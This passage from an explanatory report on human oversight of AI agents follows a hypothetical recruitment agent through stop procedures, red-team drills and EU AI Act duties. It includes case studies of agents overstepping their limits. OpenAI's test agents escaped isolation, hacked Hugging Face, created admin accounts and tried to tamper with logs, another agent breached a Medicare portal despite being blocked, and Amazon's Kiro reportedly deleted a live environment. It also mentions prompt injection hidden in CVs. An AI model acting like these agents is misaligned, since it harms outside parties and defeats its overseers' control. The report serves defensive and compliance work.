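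The company can also make a bribe less useful. If software assigns files at random among three recruiters, a candidate who pays one of them has only a one-in-three chance that she will review his application. Pressure from a superior is harder to counter, because the head of personnel has a right to give the recruiter instructions. The log should record any instruction to approve a particular case, and the recruiter needs someone outside that chain of command she can report it to.

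### Exercises that test people and software

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. Ditz and colleagues recommend doing this continuously, because software keeps changing after the first analysis. They also suggest simulated phishing messages and role play. Planted test errors measure how well the recruiter judges ordinary work, whereas these exercises test what happens when somebody tries to get around her:

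| Exercise | What the company finds out |
|---|---|
| A message "from IT support" asks the recruiter to log in through a link | Whether she reports it, and how soon |
| A test copy of the agent sends far more requests than the limit allows | Whether the gateway holds them and alerts someone |
| The approval screen goes offline | Whether the agent waits and the deputy takes over |
| A colleague posing as the head of personnel demands an immediate approval by phone | Whether she verifies the caller and records the instruction |
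| Someone edits an entry in a copy of the log | Whether the daily check finds the break |

The company can repeat the software tests many times, but it has only three recruiters to test. If all three report the fake message, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The exercise is more useful for finding practical faults, such as a recruiter who recognised the message as fake but didn't know whom to tell.

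As with planted test errors, managers should announce that exercises will happen, but not when, and should not punish people who fail them. CISA's advice to investigate suspicious prompts depends on employees reporting them. A recruiter who was punished for approving a fake request in an exercise may not report approving a real one from an attacker, and the company would then miss its chance to lock the account in time.

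## Detecting, stopping and reversing an agent's actions

Some harmful actions will get through the approval gate however well the company protects it, and others never go to a person for approval. Suppose the company lets the recruitment agent send rejections for one vacancy without approval, which puts the recruiter on the loop. On Tuesday morning, a software update leaves the agent unable to read scanned documents, and it starts rejecting everyone who sent one. The recruiter has to stop the harm quickly and reverse as much of it as she can.

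### From the alert to a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. Getting the agent there takes six steps:

1. An alert reaches someone. The recruiter might see that rejections have tripled, or an applicant might phone to complain.
2. A person with the authority to stop the agent decides whether to do so.
3. She gives a stop command that works outside the agent. The gateway between the agent and its tools then refuses every further tool call. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her messages found out.
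4. The company cancels the agent's passwords and keys, along with any accounts the agent has created.
5. It halts whatever the agent has set in motion, such as emails scheduled for the afternoon or a second agent that books interviews.
6. People use the log to list what the agent did, repair what they can and tell those affected.

Steps 4 and 5 are easy to forget because the agent already looks stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on OpenAI's own systems. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

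A safe state only has to prevent further harm, and a company can usually define one for an agent that acts only through its gateway. For the recruitment agent, it might mean that the agent sends nothing and changes no records, while the inbox still accepts applications and a person takes over the day's interviews. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that agents that place orders or execute transactions may have no clearly defined safe state, and that the Act's stop requirement treats halting as straightforward. They are right that halting an agent doesn't undo a payment, but a safe state doesn't have to reverse past actions.

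### Pausing, stopping and undoing

A pause holds back the agent's next action but keeps its work, so the agent can continue later. A stop ends the run and withdraws the agent's access. Undoing means reversing what the agent has already done, which neither a pause nor a stop does.

When an alert may be false, it makes sense to pause the agent, because a false alarm then causes only a delay. The agent should reread its files before continuing, since applicants may have sent new documents during the pause.

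An abrupt stop can do harm. If the agent is rescheduling an interview and has cancelled the old appointment but not yet booked the new one, the candidate is left with no appointment. If it has sent 200 of 390 emails without recording which, a restart may send some twice. A stop may also hurt people who depend on the agent's work, such as candidates waiting for directions to an interview that afternoon.

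Software can prevent some of the problems caused by stopping an agent partway through a task. It can treat linked steps as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A stop command then either cancels the unfinished unit or lets it finish first. Giving each email a unique number prevents the agent from sending duplicates after a restart. Other unfinished work, such as interviews, has no such remedy, and someone must decide in advance who will take it over. In trading, unfinished work includes open orders, and EU rules on automated trading require a function that cancels them.

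Responders also need to keep the evidence. Wiping the agent's machine immediately may stop the harm but destroy the only record of what needs repair.

### How delay becomes damage

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is

actions before the stop = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the recruitment agent makes 20 tool calls a minute. The recruiter notices the problem after 15 minutes, takes five more to decide to stop the agent, and the stop takes effect a minute later. By then the agent has made 20 × (15 + 5 + 1) = 420 calls. At six calls per applicant, that is 70 applicants.

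Of those actions, 300 happen before she notices, 100 while she decides and 20 while the command takes effect. A stop button that worked in ten seconds instead of a minute would prevent about 17 of them, while noticing five minutes sooner would prevent 100.

How quickly she notices a fault depends on how she checks. If she looks at a dashboard once an hour and faults begin at random times, a fault runs for an average of 30 minutes, or 600 actions, before she looks, even if she then recognises it immediately. If she instead reviews a random tenth of rejections and catches 60% of the wrongful ones she reads, she has a 6% chance of catching any given wrongful rejection, and the first she catches will be, on average, about the 17th. An automatic alert for "file present, no readable text" could reach her after the first wrongful rejection.

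She can also cut the time to decide by pausing the agent before she investigates. This is worthwhile if

chance that the alert is real × harm during the investigation > cost of the pause

Suppose an investigation takes 20 minutes, during which the agent would reject about 65 more applicants. If the alert is real and a tenth of those rejections are wrongful, the harm is about €65,000, using the earlier figure of €10,000 each. Even if only 15% of alerts are real, letting the agent continue costs an average of almost €10,000 per alert, while pausing recruitment for 20 minutes costs next to nothing.

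### Limiting damage that nobody has noticed yet

The company can hold every rejection email for 30 minutes before sending it. In the example with a 21-minute delay, this would stop all 70 emails. A ten-minute hold would let through 11 minutes' worth, or about 37. The hold has to be longer than the whole delay to prevent all the harm, so a half-hour hold would prevent little of it if the recruiter only checks on Fridays.

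A limit on how many actions an agent can take works even if nobody is watching. The company could let the agent send 25 rejections and then make it wait until a person lets it continue. A spending limit does the same for an agent that makes payments. The limit should not reset automatically, because an agent allowed 25 rejections an hour can still send 600 in a day.

Restricted environments limit what an agent can reach. The recruitment agent could work on a copy of the database, with the company's software transferring only status changes to the real one. An accidental deletion would then leave the real records intact, but the restriction can fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company also needs measures that still work after an agent escapes its environment.

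Restoring a backup can undo the agent's changes, but it also erases all other changes made since the backup. If the company restores Monday night's database on Tuesday afternoon, it loses Tuesday's new applications and the recruiter's corrections. A more precise method is to log the old value whenever the agent changes a record. Software can then reverse only the agent's changes and skip any record that someone has edited since. The agent must not have permission to delete the backups.

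An agent's mistakes are easier to undo when it uses reversible operations, such as archiving records instead of deleting them. A sent email cannot be undone, though a correction sent within the hour may repair most of the harm.

### Three incidents compared

| | Amazon's Kiro | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | Mid-December 2025 | July 11, 2026 | June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia) |
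| Who noticed | Not in Amazon's public statement | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20 | OpenAI, by August 12, when it reviewed old runs |
| When it stopped | After a reported 13 hours | July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents' access | The run apparently ended on its own |
| Repair | Service came back | New credentials; nobody can be sure of recalling copied code and data | Agency can fix the flaw but not undo the disclosure |

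### Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is an Amazon tool that writes software and can act on live systems. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cited four people who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A system for Amazon's cloud customers was then interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any software tool or with manual work. The company says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false". Gardhouse and Oueslati's description of a "regional outage" makes the event sound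 larger than Amazon says it was.

The two explanations of the cause are partly compatible, since an engineer may have given Kiro too much access and Kiro may then have used it to delete something. Amazon denied in its statement that AI was the cause, but neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. An Amazon spokesperson also told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation by default (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). This protects a system only if Kiro's users keep that setting and read the requests.

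If the Financial Times is right, the delay formula helps little here, because it counts actions and a single action did the damage. A faster alert could have led to an earlier repair but could not have prevented the deletion. Stopping the agent abruptly after it had deleted the environment but before it had recreated it could even have made things worse. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, rightly applies before an agent or engineer acts.

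### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to solve the test's problems in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions. OpenAI's report describes several earlier occasions when staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The problem continued |
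| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later |

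In June, then, the problem was the decision rather than the alert. Staff connected the scanning to a hacking test, where it may well have looked normal. A hiring manager who sees hundreds of rejections might likewise think the agent is working as intended.

Stopping the agents on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion either. OpenAI interrupted them on July 5, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing two days later. On July 8, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. The recruitment company should therefore restart its agent only after someone has found the cause and tested the fix, ideally on a copy of the database.

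Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. According to Dubach's summary of its technical timeline, Hugging Face cut the agents' access on July 13. OpenAI's alert came six days later and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that had not contributed to the intrusion. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

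The delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes on July 19 was long for software that acts so quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 reconstructed actions for July 11, the busiest day, or about 5.3 a minute. At that average rate, agents could take almost 1,800 actions during the delay. The agents in OpenAI's systems on July 19 may have worked at a different rate, but in that time they obtained stored credentials and created another administrator account.

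There were also many agents to stop. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate environments between July 7 and 13 and reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. Stopping one agent would have left the others running, and an overseer who relied on logs the agents could access might have missed some of their actions.

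The two companies could undo only part of the damage. They could replace credentials and rebuild machines, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But agents had downloaded four private collections of code, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

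OpenAI's monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible reversal of the June decision, because doubt now leads to a pause. But an agent working at the average rate of July 11 could still take 320 actions in that hour. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

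### The Medicare portal

On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, but did not access individual patient records.

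Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of old runs. On September 10, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15.

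That was 88 days after the access. OpenAI took 54 days to record the access and another 29 to tell the agency, which took five more to confirm it. The agent's activity had apparently lasted about an hour, so by then there was nothing left to stop. The delay still mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it in the meantime.

In its first message, OpenAI also said that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it later stated that the agent had retrieved some. An organisation that believes such a message has no reason to replace its credentials. The company apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have responded better.

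### When nobody watches the right signal

According to its technical report, OpenAI was already using software in June and July to read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it concentrated on the agents its staff used for coding rather than on research and testing. The alerts that reached responders were about a network scan, a crashed service and unusual account activity. These alerts led them to problems inside OpenAI, but the company learned of the harm in Australia only by searching old records.

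OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company designed the system after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate with this claim. The review that uncovered the Medicare incident covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alerts per billion runs, and staff might again dismiss a real one.

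The systems the agent targeted also had signs of what it was doing. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks on the Medicare portal had told the agent "no". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems failed to detect the breach. Repeated refusals are a useful warning to those running the agent and those running the target, because an agent doing permitted work should rarely be refused.

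The recruitment company's agent couldn't read scans but otherwise worked normally, so a status dashboard would have shown "agent running, no errors" all Tuesday morning. The recruiter needs to see figures that change when applicants are harmed, such as the share of rejections for missing documents and the number of files without readable text. Each figure needs a threshold, a named person who receives the alert and an automatic pause if that person doesn't answer. Applicants also need a phone number or address that reaches someone who can pause the agent, because they may notice a wrongful rejection first.

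The company can measure its delays with a drill. It gives a test copy of the agent a batch of unreadable certificates, blocks all real emails and records when someone notices the problem, when that person decides what to do and when the last tool call runs. It should repeat the drill on a Saturday, because the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and the agents kept their access until the Monday.

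## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The recruitment company has so far chosen its own safeguards, but the EU's AI Act will make some of them compulsory from December 2, 2027. The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. If the company buys its agent, the supplier is the provider and the company is the deployer.

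### When an agent falls under the Act

The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. An agent that reads CVs and changes records easily meets this definition.

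The Act's requirements depend mainly on what the system is for. It bans a few practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, and imposes light duties or none on most AI. The rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, of which there are two kinds. The first is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is a system intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or recruiting staff.

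The recruitment agent is of the second kind, because Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, includes automated tools for matching and ranking candidates.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that people carry out. An agent that only books interviews with candidates the recruiter has already chosen might qualify. The screening agent would not, because it assesses applicants from their personal data and is therefore almost certainly profiling them. Systems that profile people can never use the exemption, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

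The company's agent remains high-risk even if the recruiter approves every decision, because its purpose is still to select candidates. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

### Who counts as the provider

If the company instead buys a general office agent and tells it to screen applications, whether the agent is high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier gives it in instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent sold for general use as high-risk if the supplier does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when such uses are feasible and foreseeable.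 Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

If the supplier has properly excluded recruitment, the company takes on the provider's duties by using the agent for it anyway:

| What the company does | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| Buys a recruitment agent and uses it as instructed | The supplier |
| Builds its own recruitment agent on a model it has licensed | The company |
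| Puts its own name on a supplier's recruitment agent | The company, though the two can divide the duties by contract |
| Substantially modifies a supplier's recruitment agent | The company |
| Uses a general agent for recruitment although the supplier excluded this | The company |

The fourth case, substantial modification, can easily happen by accident. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it assessed the system, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the supplier assessed an agent that only drafts rejections, and the company connects it to outgoing email, the company may have become the provider.

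The company might then lack the information a provider needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, normally requires the original supplier to give a new provider the technical documentation, a list of known failure modes and access for testing. A supplier that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one has no such duty. In that case, the company would have to prove that the agent permits effective oversight without knowing much about how it works, so it should check before buying whether the supplier has ruled out high-risk use.

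### When the duties begin

Many websites still give August 2, 2026, as the start of the high-risk duties. That was the original date for the listed uses, but the amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment
- August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products

The European Union justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The duties hardly changed. The amendment moves most of the requirements for machinery, such as factory robots, into separate legislation, which must apply by August 2028.

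The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If the supplier launches its recruitment agent in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged, the company could still use it in 2030 without complying with the Act's oversight rules, and the supplier could keep selling that version to new customers. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the system has not changed.

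This exemption may not last long for agents, because suppliers update them often. The Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent to a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, though redesigning a button probably would not.

Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes an exception for tools that only assist a person who delivers the final answer. An agent that replies to candidates on its own must identify itself as AI, while one that drafts replies for the recruiter to send may not have to. Other laws also apply already, including the data protection rules on automated decisions.

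### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively" or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also does not require anyone to watch every action live, so reviewing a sample could be part of a lawful arrangement.

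**Paragraph 2** defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a hiring manager treating the agent's shortlist as final. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A supplier that knows its agent can't read some scans should therefore fix the agent first, rather than just leave the recruiter to catch the resulting rejections.

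**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that only drafts them. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an approval gate for rejections, and the company could limit how long one recruiter reviews requests. The provider must identify both kinds of measures before the system goes on sale.

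**Paragraph 4** lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that some scans are unreadable and sees when rejections for missing documents rise |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The supplier's training includes cases where the agent is wrong |
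| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can see which file and which tool result led to "requirements not met" |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can restore an applicant, and the agent cannot reject him again on its next run |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop command blocks every further tool call and cancels scheduled emails |

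Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. A warning on the recruiter's screen might satisfy a narrow reading of point (b), but the supplier would still have to meet the broader requirement of effective oversight in paragraph 1.

The wording of point (d) is "disregard, override or reverse", so it does not require every action to be reversible. The recruiter cannot reverse a rejection email once it is sent, but she can override the rejection if the software holds the email long enough for her to see it. Researchers disagree about how well the stop requirement and other parts of this list suit agents.

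**Paragraph 5** applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover the recruitment agent, or a tool that only checks that a candidate is who she claims to be.

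The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. The rule also does not specify what evidence each person must look at, so both may rely on the same poor image.

### Who must do what

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. It depends on several other articles, some of which bind the deployer. For a recruitment agent that the company buys and uses as instructed, the main duties are:

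| Subject | Supplier (provider) | Recruitment company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the agent | Report new risks to the supplier |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Make the agent record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Instructions (Articles 13 and 26) | Describe accuracy, limits, known risks and oversight measures | Follow the instructions |
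| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Make approval, override and stopping possible | Appoint competent people with training, authority and support |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Make the agent accurate and resistant to faults and attacks | Use suitable input data, where it controls the data |
| Problems (Articles 26 and 73) | Investigate and report serious incidents | Suspend use if the agent poses a risk, and inform the supplier and the authority |
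| Information for applicants (Articles 26 and 50) | Ensure that the agent identifies itself as AI | Tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them |

Article 9 requires risk management for as long as the system is in use. The supplier must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks it can't remove. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, if the supplier can have unreadable documents sent to a person automatically, it should do that rather than just mention them in the manual. The supplier must also test the agent against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.

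Article 12, which covers logs, is less specific. It requires records that help people find risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A recruitment agent's log might therefore record that a tool ran but not what it returned. The company should check what the log records before buying, because without the tool's results nobody could tell an unreadable certificate from a missing one.

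Article 15 covers attacks as well as errors. The supplier must protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour or output, including, where appropriate, through inputs designed to make the model err. An instruction hidden in a CV fits this description. The level of security need only be appropriate to the risks. The article concerns the AI system and does not mention the overseer's login, her computer or the people who might bribe her.

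### What the company owes its overseers

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recruiter may lack competence if they have never assessed a foreign certificate, and lacks authority if the hiring manager can overrule them at will. Support should include enough time to review each request properly.

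The Act gives no figures for its oversight requirements. It doesn't limit an overseer's workload or prohibit her from benefiting by approving the agent's output. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources, as long as it carries out the measures the provider specifies. A provider can therefore improve oversight a lot by writing precise instructions, such as a maximum number of reviews per shift.

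A separate duty covers all staff who work with AI, not just those who oversee high-risk systems. The original Act required companies to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI. Since the amendment, companies only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing a particular level. The amendment does not weaken Article 26, so the recruiter will still need to be competent once the high-risk duties apply.

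### Reporting a serious incident

Suppose a software update makes the agent reject everyone who sent a scanned document. Once the recruiter sees that the agent may endanger applicants' rights, the company must stop using it and tell the supplier and the national supervisory authority without undue delay.

Stricter rules apply if the fault amounts to a serious incident. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One misread certificate probably does not qualify, but a fault that excludes nearly everyone with a foreign certificate might, because it could breach anti-discrimination law.

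1. The company immediately informs the supplier, and then the authority.
2. The supplier reports to the authority as soon as it establishes that the agent caused the incident or probably did. It must do so within 15 days of the moment when it or the company became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
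3. The supplier investigates. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

The supplier can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. For comparison, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

The report usually goes to a national authority. Under the amendment, it goes instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if the agent's supplier, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model the agent runs on. The recruitment company would still answer to its national authority, so two authorities might examine the same rejected applications.

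### What official guidance adds

The most detailed official advice on Article 14 comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). Its guide of December 10, 2025, draws on a Spanish pilot programme with companies. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to update it after the amendment.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, with a person validating each action even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend having people review the results after the system has acted, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. This advice is much stricter than the Act, which only requires measures in proportion to the risks.

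The guide's two examples of validating "each action" are a doctor who validates each insulin dose and an official who validates each award of financial aid. The equivalent in recruitment is a decision about an applicant, not a tool call such as opening a file. One recruiter could not keep up with every tool call, but could make 400 decisions in 20 hours at three minutes each. This would save the company little time compared with reading the applications without an agent.

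Whatever the oversight arrangement, AESIA calls for a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. AESIA also calls for the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did.

To test for automation bias, the guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. AESIA would restrict it to test environments because a deliberate error during real work might lead to an actual mistake.

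The drawback of that caution is that a recruiter who expects faults in a training session will probably do better there than in her real work. Planting test errors in the real queue is more realistic, and discarding the resulting emails reduces the danger that concerns the agency. Article 14 requires neither method, and the company could use both.

The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. It published draft guidelines on this on May 19, 2026, and consulted on them until June 23. The final version will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised further guidelines on how to meet the requirements, which should cover Articles 14 and 26.

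### The missing standard

Providers are also waiting for a European technical standard on oversight. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has adopted such a standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees would have to show why.

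The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, they had by then published only one of the requested standards, on quality management for providers. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

The delay matters more for recruitment than for some other uses, because the supplier assesses its own compliance and no outside body has to certify the agent before it goes on sale. Until the standard exists, the supplier has to decide for itself what effective oversight means, and it may learn only from a later inspection that the authority disagrees. The company should therefore ask the supplier for evidence that overseers catch the agent's errors, and not rely on the declaration of conformity alone.

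### Penalties

A provider that fails to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum. Supplying an authority with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

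For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts is the maximum. The European Union extended this rule in 2026 to small mid-caps, the next size up. The difference can be large:

| Company | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with a turnover of €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Large company with a turnover of €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
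| Large company with a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

These are upper limits. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted negligently or on purpose. Records of staffing, training and test results could therefore help the recruitment company, even if its recruiters missed some wrongful rejections.

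The AI Office can also charge the providers it supervises up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to obey an order. Authorities can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market, and complying may cost a supplier more than the fine. All of these penalties fall on the supplier or the company, not on a recruiter who approves a wrongful rejection as part of her job.

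## How the AI Act's oversight duties fit agents, and where they do not

The recruitment agent falls under the AI Act, but lawyers disagree about what the Act's oversight duties mean for it. Legislators drafted most of the text before agents were widely used, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet, so lawyers argue largely from the Act's wording.

### Two analyses from 2026

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that existing law already covers agents. The Act never defines "agent", and they think this is deliberate because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both an agent that asks before every step and one that never asks. The same model with the same tools can therefore face very different duties depending on its use. Only the transparency rules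 apply if it summarises meeting notes, but the supplier must meet all the high-risk requirements if it screens CVs.

The paper turns these requirements into twelve steps for providers. All of them depend on an inventory of every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a supplier cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates the hiring manager liked, and after a year it favours people who resemble them. Nobody has updated it, yet it no longer behaves like the agent the supplier assessed. The Act doesn't make clear whether such a gradual shift is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The paper recommends saving the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular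 intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that the Act applies to most agents but argue that its rules fit them badly in five areas:

| Area | Their objection | What it means for recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy requires a right answer, which many agent tasks lack | A certificate is either valid or not, but there is no single correct shortlist |
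| Misuse | The Act says little about people who misuse or manipulate agents | An applicant can hide an instruction in a CV |
| Privacy | Data rules assume that information stays in one context | The agent may look up applicants on social media |
| Equity | The rules on bias assume occasional checks | The agent may begin to favour one group between checks |
| Oversight | The Act assumes that people can follow an agent live and stop or reverse its actions | Applicants may read a rejection before the recruiter does |

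On equity, Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment does not cover private employers' systems. The recruitment company could therefore start using its agent without such an assessment.

The objection about misuse is weaker for prompt injection, which the Act's cybersecurity rules arguably already cover. The objection about performance is stronger. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into steep discounts. After improvements it did much better in Anthropic's offices, yet at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. An overseer could not have learned from an overall accuracy figure which of its decisions to watch. Likewise, a figure of 97%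 accuracy is of little use to the recruiter if most of the errors involve scanned certificates.

The two papers disagree less than it might seem, because Nannini and colleagues tell suppliers how to comply with the current law, while Gardhouse and colleagues tell policymakers where that law fails.

### Must a person approve every action?

One argument for having a person approve an agent's actions in advance is that some harm cannot be undone. Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks, and a recruiter cannot prevent a wrongful rejection that the applicant has already read. Spain's supervisory agency recommends approval of each action for most high-risk uses. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for controlling agents while they run, describes a person's logged approval or rejection of a proposed action as exactly what the Act envisions.

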